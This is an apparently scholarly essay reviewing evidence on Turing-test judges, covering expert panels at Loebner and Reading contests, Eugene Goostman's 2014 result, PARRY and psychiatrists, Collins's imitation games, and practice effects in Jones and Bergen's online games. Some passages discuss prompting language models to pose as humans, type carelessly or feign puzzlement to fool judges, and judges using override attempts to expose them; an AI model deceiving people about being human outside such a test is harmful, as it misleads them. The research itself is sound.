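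In the answers that Zhao and colleagues collected, typing errors still distinguished people from GPT-5. But a model instructed to type carelessly would mislead a judge trained on those answers, and the judge usually can't know what instructions the model has. A clue can also stop working when a new model replaces an old one, as length did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

A judge who combines several clues should be harder to mislead, because the prompt would have to disguise all of them. The experienced ChatGPT users in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) seem to have done this. *Beyond Detection* (2026) reports that they looked at originality, clarity and formality as well as typical AI vocabulary, and could still recognise text from o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model.

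Jones and Bergen suggest that researchers could teach judges to use override attempts, one of the strategies associated with high accuracy in their games. These messages test how the machine behaves instead of how it writes, so making spelling mistakes doesn't help it pass. But an organiser could prompt the model to respond like a puzzled person, and judges would then need a different question. Milička and colleagues' results don't settle whether feedback would help judges against such a prompt, because their GPT-4o wasn't instructed to deceive anyone. An experimenter could train judges with feedback against one prompt, then test them against a second prompt written to avoid whatever they had learned.

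## Judges who know about computers and judges who do not

Turing wanted to exclude judges who know how conversational programs work, but organisers have sometimes invited them. These experts should have a higher sensitivity than naive judges, because they know which questions programs tend to answer badly. They may also be more suspicious, after seeing many programs and few convincing ones, and so mistake more people for machines. Organisers have rarely tried to measure either effect, but several contests have produced some evidence.

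### Loebner panels after 1991

The ten judges of the first Loebner contest, in 1991, were members of the public with no expertise in computing. In December 1993 the organisers instead invited eight journalists, including the editor of Education Week (1994), who questioned five people and three programs. Five of the eight judges mistook the person who discussed abortion for a program. This person had claimed to be pro-life, then switched to pro-choice and explained, "I love a good argument." Two judges made the same mistake about a martial arts enthusiast who wrote imperfect English. The journalists therefore got at least seven of their 40 verdicts on people wrong (18%), about the same as the 15% in 1991.

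The 1995 judges worked in the computer industry, and programs did worse that year, but the organisers had also lifted the ban on trick questions. In 2000 the contest moved to Dartmouth College. According to The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest*, judges were right 91% of the time after five minutes and 93% after 15, far above the 70% Turing had forecast for that year. Asking what the letter M looks like upside down worked well. Still, three of the four human witnesses were each mistaken for a computer by at least one judge.

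From 2004 to 2007 the panels included several specialists but were still mixed. *2008 Loebner Prize* (Shah, 2009) lists AI researchers, computer scientists, journalists and philosophers among the judges. In 2007 a computer scientist sat with a philosopher, a psychologist and a lecturer in English. The highest score that any judge gave a program fell from 48 in 2004 to 28 in 2006. Shah attributes the low scores to the switch from two-party to three-party tests, but the 2004 contest already used three-party tests. The fall could equally come from different judges, different programs, or a new system in 2006 that sent messages one character at a time.

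Each program faced only four judges a year in this period, so the panels' decisions are a poor guide to what other judges would have decided. A program that fools a quarter of judges would fool nobody on a four-person panel about a third of the time (0.75⁴ = 0.32).

The 2009 contest took place at a conference on speech technology, with a panel that Smithsonian magazine's *Man or Computer?* describes as scientists. One of the judges, the computational linguist Shalom Lappin, wrote to Language Log's *Our love was real!* (2009) that none of them had any difficulty after the first or second turn. Lappin looked for sudden changes of topic, willingness to let the judge take over, ability to follow pronouns and half-sentences, and typing errors that the writer then corrected. This is the clearest report of knowledgeable judges doing well, but it is one judge's recollection, and no lay panel questioned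 the same programs for comparison.

The program Suzette won the 2010 Loebner Prize because a single judge voted it human. Its replies had become irritated, then angry, then bored, and it had threatened to hang up. According to Slashdot's *Chatbot Suzette Wins 20th Annual Loebner Prize, Fools One Judge* (2010), the human witness in that round was confusing and vague. Knowing about programs is of limited help to a judge when the human witness is hard to recognise as human.

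In 2011 the organisers added a panel of four junior judges, who saw the same four programs as the main panel. The juniors ranked Rosette, the main panel's winner, last, and Tutor, which the main panel had ranked last, joint first. In 2013, when the main panel was four professors, including the AI researcher Roger Schank and the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the junior panel agreed with them almost exactly. With so few judges, neither result is strong evidence about age or expertise.

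### The Reading finals of 2008

Kevin Warwick, then a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, and Huma Shah, a researcher there, ran the 2008 contest. They wanted judges closer to Turing's "average interrogator". The university's *Be a part of history* invited computer novices as well as people with experience of chat programs. More than a hundred people aged 8 to 64 judged the qualifying round. In the final, each of the five programs faced 12 judges.

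Each judge in the final questioned four pairs of hidden parties side by side, with five minutes for each pair. Most pairs consisted of a person and a program, but some were controls with two people or two programs. Shah (2010) reports in *Deception-detection and machine intelligence in practical Turing tests* that programs deceived judges in five of the 60 games between a person and a program (8.33%). Elbot deceived judges three times, and Eugene Goostman and Ultra Hal once each. Two of the five deceptions involved the same judge, a journalist from The Times, who found both Elbot and Eugene more human than a woman who was not a native English speaker.

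Elbot won with three successes in 12 games, a rate of 25%. This is close to the 30% mark, but with so few games the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 53%.

Three of the judges, Floridi, Taddeo and Turilli, were philosophers who study information and computing. They wrote afterwards in *Turing's Imitation Game* (2009) that a couple of questions had usually been enough for them to spot a machine. Floridi began by asking, "if we shake hands, whose hand am I holding?" The person objected that the conversation shouldn't mention bodily contact, and the program Jabberwacky replied that "we live in eternity". Taddeo asked whether Oxford is north of London if London is south of Oxford.

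They blamed the programs' few successes on other judges' questions, such as "are you a computer?" and "do you believe in God?" Their reasoning can be put as a rule for updating the odds:

odds of a machine after the answer = odds before × (share of machines that would give this answer / share of people who would)

If 95% of people and 95% of programs would answer "no" to "are you a computer?", the judge learns nothing from that answer, because the ratio of the two percentages is 1. If 80% of programs but only 5% of people would ignore the handshake question, a reply that ignores it multiplies the odds that the respondent is a program by 16. On this view, an expert's advantage is knowing which questions produce ratios far from 1.

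But expert judges can misidentify the hidden parties. In *Hidden interlocutor misidentification in practical Turing Tests* (2010), Shah and Warwick checked the three philosophers' verdicts against the transcripts. They report that the philosophers took part in nine of the final's 96 tests and were right less than 56% of the time. The philosophers had mistaken a machine for a human and a human for a machine, and had published their article without realising they had made these mistakes. Shah and Warwick think the philosophers' style of questioning was partly to blame, because it asserted power over the hidden parties instead of building a rapport with them.

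As the organisers, Shah and Warwick had a reason to answer the criticism, but they also had the records. Their figure is consistent with five correct results out of nine, in which case the philosophers' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 27% to 81%, so it doesn't show that the philosophers were worse than lay judges. It does undermine the philosophers' claim that the first question had always been enough for them, and it makes Lappin's similar claim about 2009 harder to accept without the transcripts.

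### Eugene Goostman's thirty judges

Warwick and Shah ran two more contests, each with 30 judges and the same five programs. At Bletchley Park in 2012, Eugene's score was 29%. Warwick and Shah (2016) note in *The importance of a human viewpoint on computer natural language capabilities* that the two most accurate judges that day were non-experts, a man and a young teenage boy. This is limited evidence against the value of expertise, because the result depends on how many non-experts took part. If 20 of the 30 judges were non-experts, chance alone would put two of them at the top about 44% of the time.

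The contest that made Eugene famous took place at the Royal Society in London in June 2014. Each judge played five games of five minutes, one against each program. The organisers told judges that every game included one person and one machine, but let them mark each party separately as human, machine or unsure.

The 33% in the announcement represents ten of the 30 judges. *Can machines think?* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) includes the ten conversations and the judges' decisions. Only six of these judges had called Eugene human, and the other four were unsure. Warwick and Shah counted the unsure judges because Turing's forecast concerned the chance of a "right identification", which an unsure judge has not made. The table shows the results of four ways of counting the same 30 games.

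| What counts as a success for Eugene | Judges | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge called Eugene human and the person a machine | 2 | 7% | 2–21% |
| Judge called Eugene human | 6 | 20% | 10–37% |
| Judge called Eugene human or was unsure about it | 10 | 33% | 19–51% |
| Judge was wrong or unsure about either party | 13 | 43% | 27–61% |

Shah later wrote in *Humane Humanoids vs. Mercantile Homo Sapiens* (2017), a collection of posts, about pleading before the contest against using the "unsure" score and feeling vindicated by the hostile press coverage. Shah also says there that no machine has passed the test in the sense Turing would have envisaged.

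The judges also called five of the 30 people in Eugene's games machines, and were unsure about two more. They called the people human 77% of the time and Eugene human 20% of the time, which gives a d′ of about 1.6 and a criterion close to 0. The formula fits only roughly because the judges saw the two parties together. But they were clearly much better at telling Eugene from a person than the 2024 judges were at telling GPT-4 from a person, where d′ was 0.34.

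An ordinary three-party test would have forced each judge to pick one party as the human. Three of the 30 judges rated Eugene as more human than the person, 20 rated it as less human, and seven gave both the same label. Four of those seven called both parties human and two called both machines, although they knew that neither answer could be right. If those seven had chosen at random, Eugene's win rate would have been about 22%, close to ELIZA's 23% in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games.

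Eugene was also the best of five programs, and the top scorer in a group tends to have been lucky. Across all five, judges failed to identify the machine in 30 of 150 games (20%). If every program had a true rate of 20%, at least one would still reach ten out of 30 about a quarter of the time.

### Who the judges of 2014 were

The University of Reading's press release named two of the judges: the actor Robert Llewellyn, who played a robot in the television comedy Red Dwarf, and Lord Sharkey, who had led the campaign for Turing's posthumous pardon. Warwick and Shah add a Fellow of the Royal Society, three university professors (one of them a professor of AI) and a second actor. They acknowledge that most of the judges were very well educated and "not really" the average interrogators that Turing imagined.

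The organisers' post *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* divides the participants, both judges and hidden humans, into experts and non-experts, but gives no numbers. The experts are computer scientists, mathematicians and specialists in human language, and the non-experts include a vet, students and journalists. This definition of expertise is broad, so a mathematician counted as an expert may know less about chatbots than a technology journalist counted as a non-expert.

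Critics quickly disputed the result. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* reports the objections of one of the college's computing professors, and NeuroBanter's *The importance of being Eugene* (2014) calls the event a modest improvement in chatbots.

The six judges who called Eugene human included an expert on machines and robotics, who asked for its height, weight, gender, age and qualifications. Eugene gave its height but declined to give its weight, saying that its grandfather had taught it not to volunteer information. Floridi and colleagues would have called these wasted questions, since a program can store the answers. Another of the six evidently knew something about Turing's paper, having opened by asking whether the imitation game had been better in its original form. That judge took Eugene for a teenager and the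 person for a machine. In a game against Elbot, a program that presents itself as a robot, the Fellow of the Royal Society was unsure about both parties.

These cases show that expertise does not guarantee a correct verdict, but they don't show whether it helps. Answering that would require separate error rates for experts and non-experts, which Warwick and Shah don't give. They predict that a jury of 12 computer scientists or other experts would probably not let a machine reach 30%, and they call a test judged only by experts an interesting next step.

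### The missing comparison

The direct evidence on judges who know about computers comes mostly from small mixed panels, judges' own recollections and a few individual cases. In the 1970s, computer scientists who read transcripts of PARRY did about as well as guessing, but they could not ask questions. No published contest appears to have tested the same machine against both expert and lay judges under the same rules, with enough judges in each group to compare their error rates.

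The experts of 2008 also knew about a different kind of program. Their questions worked because programs then matched patterns in the judge's words without understanding what a handshake or a compass direction is. A current language model answers such questions easily. A machine expert today would need to know about attempts to override a model's instructions, the model's typical phrasing and the effects of a persona prompt, so skill at exposing Jabberwacky is little evidence of skill at exposing GPT-5.

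Recent contests have mostly left experts out. Temtsin and colleagues deliberately excluded computer scientists from their machine games. Jones and Bergen asked participants how much they knew about language models and found that the answers did not predict accuracy, but their participants were undergraduates and Prolific workers, few of whom build such models professionally. Comparing people who know a little with people who know slightly more could easily miss an advantage that only specialists have. Jones and Bergen list a test with expert judges as future work, and no contest since 2025 seems to have recruited AI researchers to judge a current model.

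Such a study would not need to be very large. Suppose a machine truly fools 40% of lay judges and 20% of experts in a two-party test. With 30 judges in each group, as many as Warwick and Shah had in total, the experiment would detect the difference only about 39% of the time. With about 80 in each group, it would detect it 80% of the time.

### Which judges the test calls for

Even a well-measured difference between experts and lay judges would leave open whose verdict should count.

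Kabbach gives a statistical argument for the average judge. People have different ideas of normal human behaviour because they have lived different lives. In an online discussion that Kabbach quotes, a programmer proposed to unmask machines with a remark about September 11th, arguing that any human would get the reference. Another replied that perhaps 70% of the world's population would not. A single judge's verdict therefore partly reflects the judge's background. Averaging the verdicts of a jury removes much of this effect, which addresses Hayes and Ford's complaint that the result depends on how clever the judge is. Kabbach treats judges' mistakes as part of the test, because judges who can't tell a machine from a human will be wrong about half the time.

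Averaging only removes errors that differ from judge to judge. If most of a jury believes that slang is a sign of a human, as many of the Finnish judges did, adding judges from the same population will make the estimate of that belief's effect more precise but will not reduce the effect. A defender of the average judge can accept this, because if nearly everyone holds the belief, the average judge holds it too, and a machine that exploits it has succeeded with the judge Turing specified. But Kabbach warns that the average judge will be the average of a particular community, and that psychologists usually draw participants from rich Western countries.

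Floridi and colleagues argue instead for trained judges. They point out that engineers apply tougher tests to a nuclear power station than to a central heating system, and ask why anyone would leave the testing of artificial intelligence to the untrained "man in the street", unless the aim is to fool him. If a machine succeeds only with untrained judges, the reason may simply be that they didn't know what to ask.

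A thought experiment strengthens the case for expert judges. Suppose a company froze a language model today and the public kept using it for ten years. People would probably learn its habits, and its pass rate would fall even though the model had not changed. If so, today's pass rate partly measures how unfamiliar the public is with the model. Experts who already know its habits would give a result that stays valid for longer.

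Cicero described a similar disagreement in *On Academic Scepticism*. Lucullus argues that things that look identical can still be told apart, since some chicken farmers can distinguish eggs that seem the same to everyone else. Cicero answers that needing a rare skill to see a difference counts against the claim that human senses can be relied on to find it. The farmer is the right judge of whether the eggs differ, but not of whether shoppers would notice a swap.

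Shah defends lay judges on democratic grounds, arguing that everyone will have to live with talking machines and so should have a say in what they are like. Shah asks whether we want all robots to be philosophers and computer scientists.

It is also hard to decide how expert the judges should be. The detection software GPTZero identified the person in 89% of a set of games from Jones and Bergen's experiment, while human judges did so in 55% of the same games. If the best available judge decides, and software is allowed, the language models in those games failed badly. If only human experts may judge, the organiser has to explain why their skill counts and the software's doesn't. Supporters of expert judges can reply that a pass is always provisional and lapses when someone finds a better way to tell machines from people. That standard is reasonable for a claim that a machine's conversation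 is indistinguishable from a person's, but it would be of little use to a bank that wants to know how many of its customers a fraudulent chatbot could deceive this year.

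## Judges who know the people being imitated

Insider judges know about the people a machine is imitating, whereas the specialists on the Loebner and Reading panels knew about machines. This knowledge should make insiders better than outsiders at detecting an imitation. The makers of PARRY tested this in 1972, with psychiatrists as the insiders. Sociologists later developed a version of the contest in which people pose as members of a group they don't belong to, and they have recently used it to test language models.

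### The psychiatrists who interviewed PARRY

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and colleagues built PARRY at Stanford University as a model of paranoid thinking. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) describes how the program searched each message for signs of hostile intent. An insult raised a variable called anger, a physical threat raised one called fear, and either raised a third called mistrust. The program picked its reply from lists of prewritten sentences, based on the topic and the levels of the three variables. PARRY had a strong version, in which these levels rose quickly and the replies described a delusion about the Mafia, and a weak version, which only hinted at suspicion.

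Colby's draft chapter *Validation* (1974) describes the tests. Eight experienced psychiatrists each interviewed two patients by teletype, a typewriter connected to a computer. One was a person whom hospital staff had diagnosed as paranoid, and the other was the program PARRY. The psychiatrists knew that a computer carried the messages, and some suspected that it was doing more. The researchers told them only after both interviews that one of the patients might be a program. After every reply, the psychiatrists rated from 0 to 9 how paranoid the reply was and how paranoid the patient seemed overall, and gave their reasons aloud.

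The psychiatrists found medical explanations for the program's mistakes. When one asked whether the patient had been trying to avoid the underworld, PARRY replied, "No one has any power over gangsters." The psychiatrist noticed that this didn't follow, but thought the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly. Another psychiatrist, who interviewed a real patient after PARRY, said the real patient's answers were more appropriate than PARRY's and "at least" not bizarre, but a moment later said the real patient seemed "somewhat like a put-on".

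The researchers also sent transcripts to 105 psychiatrists chosen at random from a professional directory, again without mentioning a program. Each received an interview with PARRY, an interview with a paranoid patient conducted by the psychiatrist who had interviewed PARRY, and an interview with a patient who was not paranoid. The 33 who returned ratings gave the non-paranoid patients almost all zeros for paranoia, so they were not simply finding paranoia in any typed interview.

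Among interviewers and readers combined, 15 psychiatrists rated PARRY as more paranoid than the real patient, 20 rated it as less paranoid, and six rated the two equally. Colby took this near-balance as a sign that the simulation was successful. However, these totals combine the two versions of the program. Psychiatrists rated the strong version as more paranoid than the patients and the weak version as less paranoid, so they detected differences that largely cancelled out in the totals. Only three paranoid patients took part, one of them six times, so the comparison was mostly with one person.

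### Which transcript came from the program

Colby and Hilf recall in *How to Use and How Not to Use Turing-Like Tests* (1973) that they ran a separate test to satisfy the curiosity of colleagues in artificial intelligence. They mailed 100 other psychiatrists one transcript with a patient and one with PARRY and asked which was the machine, a question the earlier psychiatrists had not been asked. Of the 41 who replied, 21 (51%) were right.

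Psychiatrists might not know what to expect from a computer, so the researchers sent the same pairs to 100 randomly chosen members of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists. Of the 67 who replied, 32 (48%) were right.

In one PARRY experiment, 33 psychiatrists rated paranoia and did not have to identify a program. In another, computer scientists identified the program 48% of the time. A common account combines the two experiments and attributes the 48% to the psychiatrists.

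The two mailings are a rare comparison of insiders with machine experts on the same material. The difference of about three points has a margin of error of 19 points either way, so either group could have had a fairly large advantage that the experiment missed. The transcripts were also poor material for judging, because nobody in them was trying to expose a program. Colby and Hilf had kept the interviewers uninformed to stop them asking irrelevant questions.

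These judges could only read transcripts, which may also matter. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found that people who read Turing test transcripts were less accurate than the judges who had asked the questions, and did worse than chance overall. Three of the same researchers later found only a small difference between the two groups. Colby and Hilf thought the ideal judges would be experts in both psychiatry and computing, and would conduct the interviews themselves. They expected their 1971 program to fail such a test.

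In a later experiment by Colby, psychiatrists knew what they were looking for when they questioned both parties. *PARRY, THE DOCTOR, and the Turing Test* (Rapp, 1990) summarises the experiment from Colby's 1981 paper. Ten psychiatrists each interviewed a patient and PARRY for 30 to 60 minutes, and after every exchange said whether they thought they were talking to a person or the program. Five of the ten identified PARRY correctly. With ten judges, the true rate of correct identification could be from about 24% to 76%. The psychiatrists were also conducting a diagnostic interview, which is not the best way to detect a program.

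### Paranoia as an excuse

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, objected that paranoia excuses bad answers. A judge becomes suspicious if a healthy person ignores a question, changes the subject or turns hostile for no reason, but may expect this from a paranoid patient. On this view, PARRY did well mainly because of the kind of patient it imitated rather than how it handled conversation.

Colby's own team produced the best evidence for the objection. They built RANDOM-PARRY, which chose PARRY's sentences at random, regardless of what the interviewer typed. Two psychiatrists interviewed it, and the researchers sent the transcripts, paired with interviews of real patients, to 200 psychiatrists. Of the 69 who answered the question about the machine, 34 (49%) were right, so RANDOM-PARRY had done as well as PARRY. The judges had failed the kind of check that ELIZA provided in later contests.

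*Validation* accepts that a test is weak if a random program can pass it, but attributes the weakness to the question asked. Colby thought that psychiatrists should rate the patients and the program on specific qualities, which would also show the program's builders what to improve. The researchers sent pairs of transcripts to another 400 psychiatrists and asked each to rate every reply on four of twelve qualities.

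The psychiatrists' ratings showed differences between PARRY and the patients that their answers to the question about the machine had not. They rated PARRY higher than the patients on failing to understand what the interviewer said, disordered thinking, bizarreness, anger, mistrust and suspiciousness, and lower on delusions. There was no significant difference on the other five qualities, including fear and depression. RANDOM-PARRY scored even higher than PARRY on failing to understand, disordered thinking and bizarreness, so PARRY fell between the real patients and the random program on these three.

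Colby could also point out that PARRY might have failed the earlier tests: psychiatrists might not have found it paranoid, or might have rated the weak version as highly as the strong one. This is a fair defence of PARRY as a model of paranoia, but it doesn't answer the objection to treating the 51% and 48% as evidence that PARRY could converse like a person.

The ratings suggest why the psychiatrists did so badly at picking out the machine. They noticed that it often failed to understand the interviewer, but may have put this down to illness, as one of the interviewers did with the remark about gangsters. Knowing the people being imitated can therefore lower a judge's sensitivity, by supplying an innocent explanation for a real clue. The computer scientists knew that programs misunderstand people, but probably didn't know how well a paranoid patient normally follows a conversation. But the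 ratings are averages over many psychiatrists, so they don't show that any one psychiatrist could have used these clues to identify the program reliably.

### People who pose as members of a group

Colby rejected Turing's original game partly because, he wrote, there are no known experts at judging "womanliness". The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans take nearly the opposite view. In their imitation games, any member of a group can judge who else belongs to it.

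The judge types questions to two hidden people, one who belongs to the judge's own group and answers honestly, and an outsider who pretends to belong. The outsider needs what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise, the ability to talk like members of a group without being able to do what they do. People acquire it by taking part in the group's conversations for a long time. *Quantifying the Tacit* (2014) reports trials with people who are colour-blind, people who are blind and people with perfect pitch, as well as games about gender and sexuality.

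Collins was the pretender in one of the best-known games. He had spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space, but could not do their calculations or help build their detectors. A physicist in the field emailed seven technical questions to Collins and to another specialist. *Studies of Expertise and Experience* adds that mathematical questions were banned, which removed an obvious way to expose him. Nine more specialists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one was Collins's. Seven could not tell which, and two picked Collins as the physicist, according to Collins (2016), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*. The identification ratio used in the Finnish test, which is 0 at chance, is

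(0 − 2) / (0 + 2 + 7) = −0.22

With only two definite answers, this is no evidence that the judges were worse than chance. But no specialist identified Collins correctly.

Around 2015, Collins repeated the exercise with several kinds of judge and eight new questions, such as whether one could separate two overlapping signals that arrived a second apart. Judges gave each answer from 1 point ("does not know" the physics) to 4 points, so the maximum for all eight answers was 32. The table's columns show who wrote the answers, and its rows show who marked them.

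| Markers | Gravitational-wave physicists | Collins | Astronomers in the same department | Social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 25 | 19 | 17 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 27 | 27 | 23 | 20 |
| 2 physicists from other fields | 22 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 other social scientists | 19 | 20 | 17 | 19 |

When the specialists judged, their own group's mark differed from the astronomers' by eight points, but from Collins's by only two. The social scientists in the last row gave everyone about the same mark, so with them as judges, the astronomers and even other social scientists would have passed as specialists.

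The table also shows how narrow insider expertise can be. The two physicists from other fields came closer to the social scientists in the last row than to the specialists, and one of them marked almost at random. Inviting physicists in general would have been a poor way to find insiders for this game. The social scientists who knew Collins's work did much better, but two markers are too few to show that reading about a field is enough.

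Insider expertise can also go out of date. When Collins judged the physicists' answers himself, he marked down correct answers about why a future detector should be underground. He had learned that the main problem was changes in the density of the air, but during his years away the physicists had decided that small movements of the ground mattered more.

### Crossing a street without sight

Collins and Evans also had sighted people pose as blind before blind judges, and blind people pose as sighted before sighted judges. The blind pretenders did better. Collins and Evans attributed this to immersion, since blind people spend their lives among people who talk about seeing, while most sighted people rarely hear blind people discuss their lives. But every judge in these games belonged to the group being imitated, so the results don't show how outsiders would have judged.

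Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) filled this gap in *The Modified Imitation Game*. They asked eight blind and eight sighted people to imagine crossing a street at a junction with traffic lights and to say what they would be thinking. Each person did this once truthfully and once while pretending to belong to the other group. The judges were 46 blind people, 39 sighted mobility specialists (who teach blind people to get around) and 136 sighted people who had little contact with blind people. They judged all 32 accounts one at a time and could not ask questions.

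The last two columns of the table are derived from the statistical model that Arsal and colleagues fitted to the verdicts, and apply to a typical judge and account.

| Pretenders | Judges | d′ | Real members accepted | Pretenders accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted people posing as blind | Blind people | 0.94 | 83% | 50% |
| Sighted people posing as blind | Mobility specialists | 0.68 | 72% | 46% |
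| Sighted people posing as blind | Other sighted people | 0.44 | 69% | 52% |
| Blind people posing as sighted | Sighted people | 0.67 | 72% | 46% |
| Blind people posing as sighted | Mobility specialists | 0.40 | 67% | 51% |
| Blind people posing as sighted | Blind people | 0.24 | 67% | 58% |

Insiders had the highest sensitivity in both directions. Blind judges did best with accounts of blindness and worst with accounts of sight. The groups also differed in other ways, including age: the blind judges were 56 on average, and the sighted judges without specialist training were 21. But greater care or experience in one group is unlikely to explain the result, because that group should then have led both times.

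Blind judges accepted sighted pretenders about as often as sighted judges did (50% against 52%), but accepted real blind people more often (83% against 69%). Their knowledge mainly helped them to recognise other blind people, an advantage that the pretenders' pass rates alone would not have shown.

Arsal and colleagues conclude that the mobility specialists had no better insight into blind people's knowledge than other sighted people, because their sensitivity was not significantly higher. The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. The specialists' d′ for accounts of blindness was almost exactly midway between the other two groups', and chance would produce a difference this large from the other sighted judges about 8% of the time. With only 39 specialists, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from working with blind people. This matters for PARRY as well,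 because a psychiatrist's inside knowledge comes from professional work, not from being a patient.

Sighted judges also caught blind people pretending to be sighted more often than one would expect given their immersion among sighted people. Arsal and colleagues mention the argument, associated with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, that nobody can fully understand an activity without being able to do it. Most of the blind speakers had been blind from birth and had never crossed a street by sight. But crossing a street is only one task, and it may depend on sight more than most topics of free conversation do.

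### Climbers question ChatGPT

Segersven and Arminen (2025), in *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, tested how well a language model could pass as a rock climber. The model has no body, but it has learned from a great deal of writing about having one. In a pilot study, climbers asked any questions they liked to tell another climber from ChatGPT-4.

In conversations with climbers, ChatGPT passed in several areas but not on physical experience. *Introducing the Competence Imitation Game* (Segersven and Mannila, 2025) reports that ChatGPT's climbing jargon and factual knowledge were convincing, but that it could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. A climber therefore had a better chance of finding the machine by asking about being frightened on a rock face than by asking about equipment.

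The climbers' success doesn't show that physical experience is a dependable clue, since it didn't help in the few rounds when Finnish judges relied on it against the newer ChatGPT 5.2. The Finnish judges' questions may have been easier for ChatGPT to answer, however, because far more people write about tiredness or the weather than about what goes through their mind halfway up a cliff. All the judges in the pilot were climbers, so it is unclear how much their expertise helped. Someone who had never climbed might have noticed the same weakness.

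### Fluency and the judges' knowledge

Segersven and Henttonen summarise two decades of imitation games by claiming that judges identify an impostor when their ability to tell members from non-members exceeds the impostor's fluency, and that the impostor otherwise passes.

Collins's second game tests this claim well because it measured the judges' ability separately. The specialists could tell real specialists from astronomers but still gave Collins nearly full credit, which is good evidence that he was fluent. The social scientists in the last row of that table would also have passed him, but they would have passed almost anyone. The street-crossing experiment also supports the claim. All the judges received the same accounts, so the pretenders' fluency was fixed, and sensitivity rose with the judges' knowledge of the group.

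The PARRY results are harder to reconcile with the claim. Psychiatrists were very good at telling members from non-members in the ordinary sense, since they gave paranoid patients high ratings and other patients zeros. RANDOM-PARRY had no fluency beyond a stock of suitable sentences, so under the claim they should have caught it easily, but they identified it only about half the time. Their skill was in separating paranoid patients from healthier people, and a program that produces nonsense about gangsters does not resemble a healthier person. The claim holds only if the judges' ability means their ability to tell members from the particular impostor they are judging.

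Knowledge that helps judges catch a human outsider can similarly mislead them about a language model. Segersven and Henttonen note that in games between people, language has consistently been the most reliable clue, because outsiders get the local way of talking slightly wrong. Even Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns. But the same clue misled Finnish judges when ChatGPT wrote in colloquial Finnish, because it had different weaknesses from a human outsider. Segersven and Henttonen therefore count the judges' understanding of AI among the things that decide a result, along with the model's competence, its prompt and whether members of the group have enough in common to recognise one another.

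Colby and Hilf's ideal judge would know both the patients and the computer. The nearest equivalent today may be professional programmers who judge a model posing as a programmer. In a game that Segersven and Mannila describe, a programmer asked how the two respondents would deal with being stuck on a task. One listed sensible steps. The other said first that it depended on the problem, and mentioned asking a colleague who knew the topic. The judge correctly identified the second as the human, partly because programming problems do differ and partly because the first answer's neat list sounded like AI. The judge used knowledge of both programming and AI, but Segersven and Mannila don't report how often programmers were right.

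## Earlier experience with chatbots and practice at the game

The programmer who distrusted a neat list of steps had probably seen many like it in chatbot answers. Most people have now used chatbots, but using one, knowing how it works and having played the game before are three different things.

People who use a chatbot daily learn how it writes as a helpful assistant, but they get no practice at telling it from a human because they always know it is a machine. Someone who knows how language models work may be able to predict their weaknesses without using them much. Returning players who are told the right answer after each game get evidence about their own mistakes, which the other two groups lack.

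People get some of this practice in everyday life, but often without learning whether they were right. *RealityTest* (2026) describes a survey of 503 people chosen to represent the UK population. Of these, 301 remembered an exchange in which they were unsure whether they were dealing with an AI or a human. They were asked how each exchange ended, and one possible outcome was that they never found out.

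### An online game with returning players

Jones and Bergen's 2023 online test is the best source on practice, because people could play as often as they liked and learned after every game whether the witness was a human or a machine. They recruited 1,979 participants through social media and analysed 4,730 games, excluding those in which a run of machines had skewed a judge's expectations. After their first game, participants could complete a survey about their age, gender, education, frequency of chatbot use and knowledge of language models.

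Judges who rated their own knowledge of language models higher were more accurate (z = 2.59, p = 0.012). Most of this effect came from the difference between judges who claimed no knowledge and those who claimed at least some. Frequency of chatbot use did not predict accuracy, and neither did age, gender or education (all p > 0.27).

The number of games a judge had played was a much stronger predictor (z = 7.43). Practised judges were more accurate with both machines (z = 7.15) and people (z = 2.52). Growing suspicion can't explain both results, because a judge who says "machine" more often gets more people wrong.

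However, people who knew about language models may have scored better because they were more suspicious, without being any more perceptive. Machines were the hidden partner in 83% of the games, so a judge could score well just by being hard to convince. In the earlier worked example, the trusting and suspicious judges did equally well when half of their partners were machines. If 83% were machines, the trusting judge would be right 52% of the time and the suspicious one 76%.

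Jones and Bergen checked for this by repeating the analysis with a d′ score for each judge. They describe the results as similar, but none of the survey answers was now a significant predictor (all p > 0.1). This weakens the case for an effect of knowledge but doesn't disprove it, because 47% of participants played only one game. For these judges, d′ is just accuracy on another scale, since the correction used to prevent infinite values gives someone who played a single game against a machine 0.67 for a right answer and −0.67 for a wrong one, however trusting or suspicious they are.

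### Who keeps playing

The 12% of participants who played four or more games must have supplied at least 29% of the analysed games, because the others played at most three each. People who are good at the game may enjoy it more and stay longer, which could make practice seem more helpful than it is. Suppose 60% of players are right 55% of the time and leave after one game, while the other 40% are right 70% of the time and stay. Accuracy would be 61% in first games and 70% in later ones, even though nobody had learned anything. Jones and Bergen's statistical model let each judge improve at a different rate, which may reduce this problem but doesn't necessarily remove it.

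Practised judges also faced a different mix of machines from first-time judges. The researchers released their prompts in batches, and the software then used the more successful ones more often. The most successful GPT-4 prompt, codenamed Dragon, played 709 of its 855 games against first-time judges. Another GPT-4 prompt, November, played only 87 of its 446 games against them. The table shows how often judges called each witness human. The figures for later games are approximate because they come from subtracting first games from the published totals.

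| Witness | Judge's first game | Judge's later games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Dragon prompt | 51% of 709 | 43% of 146 |
| GPT-4, November prompt | 43% of 87 | 28% of 359 |
| ELIZA | 15% of 39 | 24% of 132 |
| Human witnesses | 63% of 308 | 68% of 485 |

Jones and Bergen list both first-game and overall pass rates for 13 of their programs. Together, they passed 44% of the time in first games and 28% in later ones. If each program had kept its first-game pass rate, the later figure would still have fallen to about 36%, because practised judges met Dragon less often. About half of the judges' apparent improvement therefore came from facing weaker programs.

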